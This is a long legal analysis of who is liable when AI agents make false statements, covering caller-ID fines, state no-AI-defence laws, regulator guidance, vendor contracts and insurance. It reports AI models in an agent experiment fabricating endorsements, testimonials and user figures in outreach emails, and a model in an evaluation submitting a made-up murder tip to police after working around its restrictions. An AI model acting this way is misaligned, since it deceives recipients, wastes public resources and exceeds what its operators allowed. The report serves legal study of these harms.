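The best-known AI phone calls so far were political, so the sales rules did not apply. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters heard what sounded like President Joe Biden urging them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, arranged the calls and paid a magician $150 to make the recording with voice-cloning software. The recipients' phones displayed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

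In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for using a false number. Federal law prohibits callers from transmitting misleading caller ID with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put the calls on the telephone network, had already agreed to pay $1 million. American carriers attach a digital certificate to calls confirming their origin, and Lingo had given these calls the highest grade of certificate without properly checking that the customer was entitled to use the number.

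New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for telling voters not to vote, which neither penalty covered. In June 2025, a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He told the Associated Press afterwards that he would not pay the FCC's fine. The carrier was easier to punish than Kramer because it was a regulated company with a business to protect.

Kramer planned this deception himself. The software only supplied the voice, so nobody had to decide whether a machine's statement could be attributed to him or what the machine had intended. Suppose a campaign had instead used an AI agent to remind people of the election date, and the agent had made up a wrong date. If the caller ID was accurate and nobody intended to mislead, the law behind Kramer's fine would not apply, and the FCC could act only if the recipients had not consented. The rule applied to Lingo would work the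 same way in both cases, because it required the carrier to check its customer regardless of who wrote the message.

### Endorsements that nobody gave

The AI Village is a public experiment in which several AI models, each with its own computer, pursue open-ended goals together. A non-profit called Sage runs it, according to the programmer Simon Willison. In autumn 2025, four of Anthropic's Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that most of the emails contained false claims. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

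One goal was to reduce global poverty. An agent built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and the four models set out to promote it. Only the development charity Heifer International answered, with two separate refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof". A later email credited Heifer with testing the tool's loading speed, although another AI agent had run that test. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted the tool. Claude Opus 4.1, whose notes contained the refusal, eventually claimed that Heifer had validated the tool and was "deploying globally".

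The agents did much the same when they promoted a word puzzle. Opus claimed that many teachers used it as a warm-up exercise, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up user numbers and testimonials from those teachers. The emails in this batch typically started out accurate and became less so after five or ten messages. The operators found no stated intention to lie in the models' written reasoning. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails each. GPT-5's showed the same pattern, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's were truthful, though seven emails are too few to tell whether later ones would have been too.

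The experiment used 2025 models with little supervision, and a company would normally give a sales agent narrower instructions. But "promote our product by email" is a common task, and an endorsement makes a sales email more persuasive. The drift also makes testing harder, because a business that read the first five emails and approved the rest might have seen nothing wrong.

The telemarketing rules would not have covered these emails. The US commercial email law, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, lets businesses email strangers who haven't opted out. It prohibits false sender details and deceptive subject lines, but it has no general ban on false claims in the body, and ordinary recipients can't sue under it. An email from a non-profit about a free tool probably isn't commercial. If a software company made the same claims to sell a product, general consumer protection law would apply, but mainly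 regulators would enforce that too.

Some states give email recipients more rights. In *Brown v. Old Navy* (2025), the Washington Supreme Court read the state's email statute as banning any false or misleading information in a commercial email's subject line. Recipients can claim $500 per email without proving a loss. If an AI agent falsely wrote "Endorsed by Heifer International" in the subject line, the business's liability would grow with each email, as it does with each unlawful call. The business would not be liable under that statute if the claim appeared only in the body of the email.

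Other countries regulate unsolicited contact more strictly. German businesses need prior express consent to send marketing emails, even to other businesses, and British businesses generally need it to send them to individuals. Canada also requires consent, and its Competition Act prohibits materially false claims anywhere in a commercial electronic message.

A journalist who read one of the puzzle emails and deleted it would have no claim for misrepresentation, because she neither relied on it nor lost money. She would also find it hard to claim for her time. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent six mass emails to as many as 35,000 of Intel's staff. The California Supreme Court held that this was not a trespass to the company's computers, because the emails had not damaged or slowed them. The hours that staff spent reading and discussing the emails did not count as harm to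 the computers.

A foundation that paid for the benefits tool because Heifer had supposedly validated it would be in a much better position. It could point to a false statement of fact, its own reliance and the money it spent. If it had signed a funding agreement, it could ask a court to undo the agreement without showing that anyone had been careless. Fraud would depend on what the operators knew. Letting the agents continue would have begun to look reckless after the operators had read dozens of invented endorsements. The operators have since told the agents not to send unsolicited emails.

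Heifer may have had the best claim, although it lost no money and the emails praised it. The federal Lanham Act, which covers trade marks and unfair competition, prohibits using a name in commerce in a way likely to confuse people about whether its owner sponsors or approves someone's goods or services. The owner does not have to prove intent, and a court can order the sender to stop without proof of lost income. A non-profit offering a free service might argue that it was not using the name in commerce. A company selling software could not make that argument, and if it falsely claimed a well-known organisation as a customer, that organisation's lawyers could write to it before anyone it had emailed complained.

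Even a truthful email can annoy its recipient. Willison describes how the AI Village later infuriated the software engineer Rob Pike by emailing to thank him for his contributions to computing. Pike had no obvious claim under American law either.

### A tip about a murder

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a message to the Philadelphia police's website for unsolved murders. The message was written as if from someone who might have information, and it reported "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), a blog post that quotes Anthropic's account, adds that the page contained no description.

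Anthropic had been running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but did not prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form among four types of unintended behaviour, and describes the real-world impact of the cases Anthropic found as minimal.

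According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour it reported to "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. The tip doesn't fit that description very well, because the model effectively had permission to fill in the form and wrote what a person might write there. A business could make the same mistake if it let an AI agent complete forms on other companies' websites but left an action off its list of prohibited ones.

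No law applies easily to this message. Nobody was selling anything, so the rules on sales calls and emails do not cover it. A Pennsylvania statute makes it a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing that one has none. The message fits this description except for the knowledge requirement. A court would not recognise the model as knowing anything, and nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when it went out.

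A negligence claim would be stronger, since Anthropic let a model act on live websites without ruling out forms that go to the police. But the city would have to show a loss. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records, and no investigator received it. Even if detectives had spent a week on it, American courts have often refused to make careless people reimburse a city for its police and emergency services unless a statute allows it. If the tip had named a suspect, that person could have considered suing for defamation. If the victim's family had heard of a new witness and then learned there was none, they would have suffered more than anyone, but American negligence law seldom compensates distress alone.

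Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). No court had ordered the change. Public criticism may influence a company that depends on its reputation for safety as much as a small damages claim would, but it would probably influence an obscure marketing firm less.

The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, ten weeks after the model had sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police learned only from Anthropic's notice that software had written the tip.

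## Statutes and regulators that reject the defence that the AI did it

No existing law fitted the false murder tip well, but California and Utah have now passed laws on a narrower problem, barring businesses from defending themselves by blaming their software. Aesthetify argued that its chatbot had generated the invented titles autonomously, and the tribunal in *Moffatt* understood Air Canada to mean something similar. Both companies lost, although no special statute barred the argument. Regulators in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands apply consumer law that mostly ignores what a business intended.

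### What California's AB 316 rules out

Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The section covers the model developer, the supplier and the deployer, with no exception for small businesses or harmless uses.

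The section doesn't define "harm", so the buyer who lost $600 on a sofa could presumably use it, although Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, had more serious harms in mind. Her *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) mentions cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

A plaintiff would still have to prove her claim. An analysis by the California Legislature (2025) starts from the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and AB 316 does not change that rule. Amendments in September 2025 clarified that defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The law firm Baker Botts calls AB 316's prohibition on the defence that the AI did it "narrow but targeted".

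If the buyer sues the shop for negligent misrepresentation, the shop can't avoid liability by arguing that the chatbot made up the 30 days by itself. It can still argue that she had read the policy page and knew the sale was final, so the chatbot's answer made no difference to her. It can also blame the supplier for a faulty update, or the buyer for not checking.

Foreseeability is harder to separate from the forbidden argument that the AI did it. A shop could claim that nobody could have foreseen its chatbot's answer because language models are unpredictable, which is much the same argument. But negligence usually depends on whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact words that led to it, and by 2026 any business ought to know that chatbots sometimes invent refund policies. The shop's argument would be stronger if a chatbot installed to answer questions about sofas had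 accused a local teacher of theft.

AB 316 probably doesn't affect whether a chatbot can bind a business to a contract. When BMW Toronto's manager pointed out that nobody had programmed Quinn to negotiate, he was denying that the chatbot had authority, not claiming that it had harmed the customer on its own.

The section could become more important if legislators or courts gave AI systems legal personality, as Powell has argued they should. A Californian deployer could not simply blame such a system for the harm, but it could point to the fault of another "person or entity", and a system with legal personality might count as one.

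### Utah's clause and its disclosure rules

Utah acted earlier, with an Artificial Intelligence Policy Act that took effect on 1 May 2024. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 226* (2025) rewrote the relevant parts. Under the current chapter of the Utah Code, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a business accused of breaking any statute that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces can't defend itself on the ground that generative AI "made the violative statement", or that the AI carried out or helped with the unlawful act.

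The clause covers only software that simulates human conversation and produces unscripted answers. Air Canada's chatbot was probably scripted, so it would fall outside the clause. That would hardly help an airline, because a business has even less reason to deny responsibility for an answer its own staff wrote.

The clause also leaves each statute's other requirements in place. Utah's Consumer Sales Practices Act, for example, treats false statements about a buyer's rights and remedies as deceptive only if the seller makes them knowingly or intentionally. Until a buyer complained, the sofa shop's managers could therefore argue that they didn't know about the false statements, without blaming the AI.

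Utah requires a business to disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI only if the customer clearly asks. Zack Giacomelli seems never to have asked whether Quinn was a person, so a similar rule in Ontario would not have required the BMW dealer to tell him. People in licensed or state-certified occupations must disclose the AI prominently at the start of any "high-risk" interaction, which includes financial, legal, medical and mental health advice that someone could reasonably rely on for an important decision. MultiState's *AI policy overview Utah* explains that the 2025 amendments narrowed this duty to high-risk interactions.

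A business is safe from enforcement of these duties if its AI agent identifies itself as AI at the outset and throughout the conversation. That protection doesn't cover the agent's other statements, such as a false refund policy given by a chatbot that displays "I am an AI assistant" above every message.

The division can fine a business up to $2,500 for each violation of the chapter. It can also go to court, where a judge may order the business to stop, to give up the money it made and to pay that money to injured customers. Anyone who disobeys an order can be fined up to $5,000 per violation. Since the no-defence clause doesn't prohibit anything, these penalties mainly apply to failures to disclose. A false statement about refunds is penalised under whichever consumer statute it breaks.

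### The earlier disputes under such clauses

A clause like California's would not have changed the result of any of the main disputes so far.

| Dispute | Argument for the business | Would the clause bar it? | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | The airline was not liable for information from its chatbot | Yes, as the tribunal understood it | Airline lost |
| Aesthetify | The chatbot generated its answers autonomously | Yes | Company lost |
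| BMW Toronto | Nobody programmed the chatbot to negotiate | Probably not | No ruling |
| *Walters* | Nobody at OpenAI knew the answer was probably false | No | OpenAI won |
| Liang | Nobody at the company decided to offer compensation | Probably not | Company won |

The clause bars an argument that had already failed in both cases where a business relied on it. The arguments that succeeded were about knowledge or intention, and those remain available.

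The clauses may still save claimants some trouble. The Hamm court had to consider Aesthetify's argument about autonomy before rejecting it, whereas a Californian judge can now dismiss such an argument at the outset. According to Baker Botts, some AI developers have tried the defence, so people suing developers may benefit more than a shop's customers do. Courts have readily treated a chatbot on a company's own website as part of that company's business, but the developer's connection with a particular answer is less direct.

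### Why the FTC does not have to prove intent

The Federal Trade Commission enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in most kinds of business. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the agency's three-part test for deception. There must be a representation, omission or practice, it must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and it must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer decides.

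The sofa shop's answer easily meets the test. It stated a right to return the sofa, a reasonable buyer would have believed it, and people care whether they can return furniture that may not fit. The test does not depend on what the managers knew or what a language model could be said to intend.

Intent is irrelevant because the basic remedy is an order to stop, which protects future customers whether or not the business meant any harm. In *FTC v. Algoma Lumber* (1934), the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's order against lumber companies that had sold western yellow pine as "California white pine". It reasoned that even a seller who misrepresents something innocently commits a kind of fraud by keeping the benefit afterwards. A shop that keeps the buyer's $600 after discovering its chatbot's mistake is in much the same position.

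What a business knew does matter when the FTC seeks money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency could not recover customers' losses through its quickest route to court. If the deception breaks no specific rule, such as the one on telemarketing, the FTC must first win an administrative order and then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A first violation normally carries no civil penalty either. A shop whose chatbot unexpectedly invented a refund policy would mainly risk an order, and civil penalties if it then disobeyed that order.

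### Claims about AI and claims made by AI

The FTC's best-known AI cases concern what companies claimed about their products. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 it alleged that Workado had marketed an AI-text detector as 98% accurate when tests found it 53% accurate. It also sued Air AI that year over claims including that its conversational software could replace human representatives. Inside Privacy's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy* (2026) likewise says the agency's earlier AI initiatives largely concerned claims about capabilities.

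People wrote the deceptive advertising in these cases, so attribution was simple. The cases can still affect suppliers of customer-service chatbots. If a supplier promises that its chatbot never hallucinates, any refund policy the chatbot invents is evidence that the promise was false.

To bring a case over what a shop's chatbot told a customer, the FTC would have to treat the chatbot's output as the shop's own representation. The agency appears willing to do that. In *A view from DC*, an October 2026 opinion column for the privacy association IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan attributes to the FTC the view that a company is responsible for its AI agents. But the FTC's published AI policy cites no such case as precedent. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026) notes that all but one of the examples in the FTC's latest draft are hypothetical. The exception is an action over a company's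 claims about its conversational AI.

The FTC has been less willing to pursue toolmakers for what their users might write. In 2024 it penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews, but it set the order aside in December 2025, after Andrew Ferguson had become chair. Ferguson had dissented from the original order as a commissioner. According to Zweifel-Keegan, he argued that punishing a developer because others could misuse a general-purpose tool stretched the agency's authority and might discourage innovation. His objection doesn't cover a shop that uses such a tool to answer its own customers.

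The FTC's draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) mainly concerns companies that secretly steer their models towards ideological aims. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC also takes the view in the draft that hallucinations caused by technological limits do not by themselves raise concerns under Section 5, though misleading claims about how often they occur may. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, considers the distinction between deliberate steering and hallucination sensible and wants the FTC to expand it.

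This probably doesn't give retailers permission to let their chatbots hallucinate. The draft's theory is that AI companies have led people to expect the best answer the technology can give, and a hallucination doesn't make that claim false. The sofa shop's chatbot makes a different claim, that the buyer has 30 days to return the sofa, and the technology's limits don't make that true. The final version could usefully explain this difference, especially since Arnold & Porter expects the policy to create risks for businesses that customise and deploy other companies' models.

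Any such guidance may take time. The FTC approved the draft for comment 2–0 in July 2026, and comments closed on the 31st. No final version seems to have appeared since. The draft also argues that federal law overrides state laws that force companies to deceive consumers, with Colorado's AI law as its main example. That argument hardly applies to California's and Utah's no-defence clauses, which don't require anyone to change an AI system's answers.

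### Test, monitor and correct

In March 2026 the UK Competition and Markets Authority published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). It treats a business as responsible for an AI agent's conduct in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or provides the agent. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance is not legally binding and confirms existing law.

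The CMA wants businesses to consider which data and instructions an agent needs to respect customers' rights and avoid misleading them. They should test the agent before launch and fix any problems the tests reveal. If a supplier provides the agent, the business should check that the supplier has taken these steps. The CMA suggests discussing this with the supplier when buying the system.

After launch, someone with appropriate experience should regularly review the agent's conversations, along with complaints and feedback. The CMA asks for a "human in the loop" who actively checks that the agent is making correct decisions. Its examples suggest regular review of a selection of exchanges, but do not indicate how many a business should read or how often. A stricter reading could require a person to approve every answer, which would defeat the purpose of an automated chat.

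In one of them, which closely resembles the sofa case, an agent that handles refunds does not always take account of the shop's extended returns policy. The CMA advises the business to refine the agent's prompts and workflows quickly, especially if the agent talks to large numbers of people or to vulnerable customers. Aesthetify's quick repair would have met this advice. The company would have done less well on testing, because either nobody had asked the chatbot the obvious question about the two directors' qualifications or nobody had acted on the answer.

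A business that follows all of this guidance can still break the law. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits misleading commercial practices on much the same terms as the EU rules that Aesthetify broke, so a false answer can be unlawful however carefully the business tested its chatbot. Testing records would matter more when the CMA decided whether to act and how large a fine to impose. A court might also consult the guidance in a negligence case. It gives a claimant a list of precautions to compare with what the business did, which the claimant in *Moffatt* lacked.

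The fine can be up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or £300,000 if that is higher. The business may also have to compensate customers. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide for itself that a business broke consumer law; before then it had to go to court. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) reports that these powers apply to conduct by AI agents in the same way as to conduct by humans. These powers probably change a deployer's risk more than the comparison with employees does, because the maximum fine grows with the size of the business.

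It is less certain whether the CMA will investigate chatbots' mistakes. Its first eight investigations under the new powers, opened in November 2025, concerned online pricing practices such as hidden fees and misleading countdown timers. The CMA would be unlikely to prioritise a single wrong answer about a sofa, but it would be more likely to act if a national chain's chatbot gave the same answer to thousands of customers and complaints followed.

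The sofa buyer may not need the CMA. British consumers have a separate right, older than the 2024 Act, to undo a purchase within 90 days if a misleading statement by the trader was a significant factor in their decision. She complained 25 days after delivery, so she could return the sofa for a full refund without proving that anyone was careless.

### The Dutch regulators and access to a person

The Dutch data protection authority (AP) and consumer protection authority (ACM) issued a joint position on chatbots on 2 October 2025. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP and ACM* (2025) calls on organisations to ensure that chatbots don't give incorrect, evasive or misleading information, to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, and to let them speak to an employee. According to *AP and ACM concerned about AI chatbots* (2025), a law firm's summary on bz.nl, businesses remain fully responsible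 for what they communicate through chatbots and need strong quality control.

The position was a statement of concern and a call for clearer European rules, so nobody can be fined for breaching it. It relies on older legal duties, including provisions of the Dutch Civil Code that require online sellers to give their contact details. The EU's rules on misleading practices apply in the Netherlands as they do in Germany.

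On 30 November 2026 the two authorities followed it with draft guidelines. Welingelichte Kringen's *Vastgelopen in de chatbot* (2026) lists five principles, including providing correct information and continuing to watch for risks. It also cites research in which only one in ten answers from municipal chatbots was correct. The guidelines are not binding either, and the authorities are accepting comments until 11 January 2027. Consumers can report problems to the ACM, which uses the reports to choose which companies to investigate but does not resolve individual complaints.

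The regulators emphasise human contact more than the American statutes do. Under the draft, a chatbot should pass a customer to an employee after failing to understand a question a few times, and should do so immediately for some subjects, such as debt or a death in the family. Those subjects would presumably have covered Jake Moffatt's question about bereavement fares.

However, an employee can correct a chatbot's mistake only if the customer mentions it, and a confident false answer gives most people no reason to ask for a human. Moffatt phoned Air Canada on the day of the chat, but the call does not seem to have revealed the mistake.

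## How the loss is divided among deployer, supplier, model developer and insurer

Courts and regulators mostly hold the deployer responsible, but a deployer that has paid may try to recover the money from the companies that made its AI agent. Its chances depend mainly on the contract it accepted when it signed up. The same would be true if Aesthetify made a claim against the outside firm that programmed its chatbot. Large suppliers publish their standard terms, so readers can trace a claim from one company to the next.

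Suppose the sofa shop's chatbot is Fin, a customer-service agent from Intercom. According to Enterprise Ireland, the company has renamed itself Fin, and the software resolves more than two million conversations a week. The terms below date from 2025, and the company has since revised some of them.

### What the supplier promises the shop

In its *Terms of Service* (2025), Intercom warrants only that its services will work substantially as its documentation describes. If they don't, Intercom must make reasonable efforts to fix the problem. If that is impracticable, either side can end the subscription, and Intercom refunds the fees prepaid for the unused period. Intercom otherwise provides the services "as is" and accepts no liability for the results of messages sent through them.

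Intercom (2025) warns in its additional terms for AI products that answers may contain material inaccuracies. It gives no warranty for them and no indemnity (a promise to cover someone else's losses and usually their legal costs). The shop also agrees not to rely on the answers, or encourage anyone else to, without independently evaluating their accuracy. That condition is hard to reconcile with the product, because customers read Fin's answers as soon as the software writes them, and a shop pays for Fin so that its staff don't have to check each one. In *Intercom AI Products*, a guide for customers' lawyers, Sher makes the business responsible for testing Fin before it goes live, which is a more realistic duty.

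The two sets of terms also shift losses towards the shop. The AI terms class Fin's answers as the shop's own data. Under the general terms, the shop is solely responsible for the accuracy of its data and must indemnify Intercom against third parties' claims relating to that data. If the sofa buyer sued Intercom over the 30-day refund, Intercom could therefore ask the shop to pay the damages and Intercom's legal fees. The contract does not cap this indemnity.

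If a careless update by Intercom caused the wrong answers, the shop could argue that it never agreed to cover the resulting loss. California law governs the contract, and courts there generally require clear wording before they make one party pay for another's active negligence. An arbitrator would probably decide the point in private, because the terms rule out most lawsuits.

### What the cap leaves with the shop

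Intercom limits its own liability to what the shop paid or owed it in the 12 months before the claim. G2's *Fin by Intercom Reviews & Product Details* lists a price of $0.99 per resolved conversation. If Fin resolves 2,000 conversations a month and the shop buys nothing else, it pays $23,760 a year.

Suppose Fin misdescribes the clearance policy for several months, and 400 buyers return their sofas for refunds. The shop gets the sofas back, but after transport and resale it loses $250 on each, or $100,000 in total. Even if the shop won every argument against Intercom, it could recover only $23,760 and would bear the other $76,240. If the loss were $1 million, it would bear about 98%.

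The cap rises with the number of conversations, whatever they are about. A car dealer whose chatbot resolved 2,000 conversations a month would have the same cap as the sofa shop, although a single wrong price cost BMW Toronto about C$7,000.

The shop probably wouldn't recover even the capped amount. It would first have to show that Fin hadn't worked as its documentation describes, and if the documentation resembles the contract, it warns that Fin can be inaccurate. The terms also exclude lost profits, consequential losses and losses from reliance, and Intercom would argue that the refunds are among these. A large airline or bank can often negotiate a higher cap or a promise about accuracy, but a shop that signs up online normally can't.

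Gabison and Xian explain that suppliers resist this liability because they can't anticipate how customers will use the AI, and so can't calculate the risk. A supplier that earns 99 cents from a conversation doesn't know whether it concerns a cushion or a car, while the shop does, and can also compare Fin's answers with its own returns policy. But Gabison and Xian also point out that users may be unable to find or repair defects in an AI agent. If Fin's search software keeps missing a clearly written line about clearance goods, Intercom is better placed to fix it. A fairer contract would make the shop responsible for bad documents and the supplier responsible for bad software, but the standard terms leave nearly all of both risks with the shop.

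### The model developer's terms

Fin can run on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Sher notes that Intercom may mix several models in one product. The shop has no contract with these developers, but Intercom does. Intercom presumably negotiated its terms, and the developers' published terms are the starting point for such negotiations.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* disclaim any warranty that its models' outputs are accurate, and require business customers to warn their users not to rely on factual claims without checking them. Anthropic's liability cap, like Intercom's, is the previous 12 months' fees. For Intercom that would be far more than the sofa shop's $23,760, since Intercom pays for the conversations of thousands of businesses. But Intercom would have little to claim from Anthropic, because its own terms had protected it from paying the shop.

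A shop that builds a chatbot directly on a developer's model has a contract with the developer. Under the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI could require the shop to indemnify it, without a cap, against third parties' claims related to the shop's application. Anthropic's equivalent is narrower. It covers claims about the data the customer supplies and about prohibited uses, so it is less clear whether it would cover claims over a hallucination in ordinary use.

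| Company | Warranty that answers are accurate | Indemnity for its business customers | Cap on its liability for a false answer | Indemnity it receives from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom | None | Intellectual property claims | 12 months' fees | Claims relating to their data, including the AI's answers |
| Anthropic | None | Intellectual property claims | 12 months' fees | Claims about their inputs or prohibited uses |
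| OpenAI | None | Intellectual property claims | 12 months' fees, unless grossly negligent or wilful | Claims about their applications or content |

All three companies protect their customers against some intellectual property claims. One likely reason is that developers choose the training data and can estimate that risk, but the risk of false statements is harder for them to estimate because whether "you have 30 days" is true depends on the shop.

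### When an outsider can sue the supplier or the developer

The caps don't bind the sofa buyer because she never agreed to them. If the shop went bankrupt, she might want to sue Intercom, but she would need her own claim against Intercom.

In England the buyer would have to show that Intercom had assumed responsibility to her. Many American courts use a test from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, under which a business that carelessly supplies false information is liable to the limited group of people it means to guide or knows its client means to guide. Intercom knows that shops use Fin to guide their customers, so she would have an argument. Intercom would reply that it supplied software and the shop supplied the information. That reply is convincing if the shop uploaded an outdated policy, but much less so if Fin contradicted a correct one. In California, AB 316 would stop Intercom from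 arguing that the AI had acted autonomously, but the buyer would still have to show that Intercom owed her a duty of care.

Defamation doesn't require any relationship between the parties, so Mark Walters could sue OpenAI and Robby Starbuck could sue Google without having been customers. Both sued over services that the developers ran themselves. Suppose the sofa shop's chatbot accused a rival of selling stolen furniture. To win against Intercom or the model's developer, the rival would also have to persuade a court that the company it was suing, and not just the shop, had published the accusation.

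### *Mobley v. Workday*

The best-known direct claim against an AI supplier is Derek Mobley's suit against Workday. Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. He received only rejections, often within minutes (Chang 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). He sued Workday in February 2023 but did not sue any of the employers.

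The federal employment discrimination laws Mobley relied on define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint but allowed part of an amended one to proceed in July 2024. Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) reports that she rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency but accepted, at that early stage, that it could be the employers' agent. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), it was plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates. Lin observed that the software was not "simply implementing in a rote way" the employers' criteria.

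Under this theory, the legal agent is Workday, a company, so the ruling is compatible with the rule that software can't be an agent. In May 2025 Lin let the age discrimination claim proceed as a nationwide collective action. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that in June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under Californian law. Nobody has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

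A principal must control its agent, which is a difficulty for Mobley because employers can't see how Workday's software ranks people. Chang answers that they can still reconfigure it, audit it, overrule it or cancel the contract, and that a right of control counts even if nobody uses it. The right to cancel is weak evidence, since almost every customer has it, but the power to reconfigure and overrule is much closer to giving an agent instructions. The sofa shop has similar powers over Fin, because it chooses the documents and writes the guidance. Intercom denies in its terms that any agency exists, but under § 1.02 of the *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* such a label doesn't settle the question. Chang would distinguish suppliers whose software takes part in decisions from those that merely provide a tool, such as a database. Fin writes the answers itself, so it looks more like Workday's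 software than like a database.

Yet proving that Intercom was the shop's agent would do little for the sofa buyer. The discrimination statutes make an employer's agent directly liable, but the ordinary law of contract and misrepresentation does not. An agent who makes a contract for a named principal is normally not a party to it, so she could not enforce the refund promise against Intercom. Agents are liable for their own torts, but she would still have to prove that Intercom owed her a duty and was careless, just as she would if it were not an agent. The agency argument would mainly help her sue the shop, which is already easier to sue.

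*Mobley* should therefore apply most readily to statutes that expressly impose duties on agents. It may also encourage judges to consider what a supplier's software does for the deployer when deciding whether the supplier owes third parties a duty of care.

### Why the EU's new product liability rules rarely apply

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of fault. The supplier of a defective AI agent could be liable as its manufacturer, and the model developer as the maker of a component. Neither could use contract terms to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person. Courts can order defendants to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product is defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult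 to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The directive wouldn't help the sofa buyer, because it doesn't cover pure economic loss. It compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. A false refund policy, an invented medical title or an unjustified accusation of fraud normally causes none of these. Companies can't claim at all, so the Munich publishers couldn't have used the directive against Google.

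A patient who became ill after following a clinic chatbot's advice would have suffered a kind of harm that product liability covers, but her claim might still fail because the harm came from information. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice does not make a printed newspaper a defective product. The revised directive's preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product.

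A supplier could argue that a chatbot's false answer is mere information too. The patient could reply that the newspaper only printed a columnist's mistake, whereas the chatbot's software created the false advice. She could say this is a defect in how the product works. Her argument seems stronger, but it is untested.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped claimants who had to prove fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A claimant would have had to prove that the defendant was at fault, that the fault had probably influenced the AI's output, and that the output had caused the damage. The court could then have presumed that the fault caused the output. For systems that EU law does not class as high-risk, which would include most customer-service chatbots,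 the presumption would have applied only if the link between the fault and the output was excessively difficult for the claimant to prove.

Under the proposal, the sofa buyer might not have needed to show that poor testing caused the wrong answer, but she would still have had to prove that the testing was poor and that she had relied on the answer. The proposal also left national courts to decide whether claimants could recover pure economic loss. Its withdrawal therefore deprives claimants of some help with technical evidence, but it doesn't affect claims that need no proof of fault, such as the one against Aesthetify.

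### What ordinary insurance no longer covers

A deployer that can't pass a loss to its supplier may have insurance. Many American businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, which covers bodily injury, property damage and a group of wrongs called "personal and advertising injury" that includes defamation. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI.

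Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three general liability exclusions for generative AI. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes bodily injury and property damage under the coverage for a business's products and finished work. The definition of generative AI, quoted in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, covers any machine-learning model that can create content or responses, which clearly includes a shop's chatbot.

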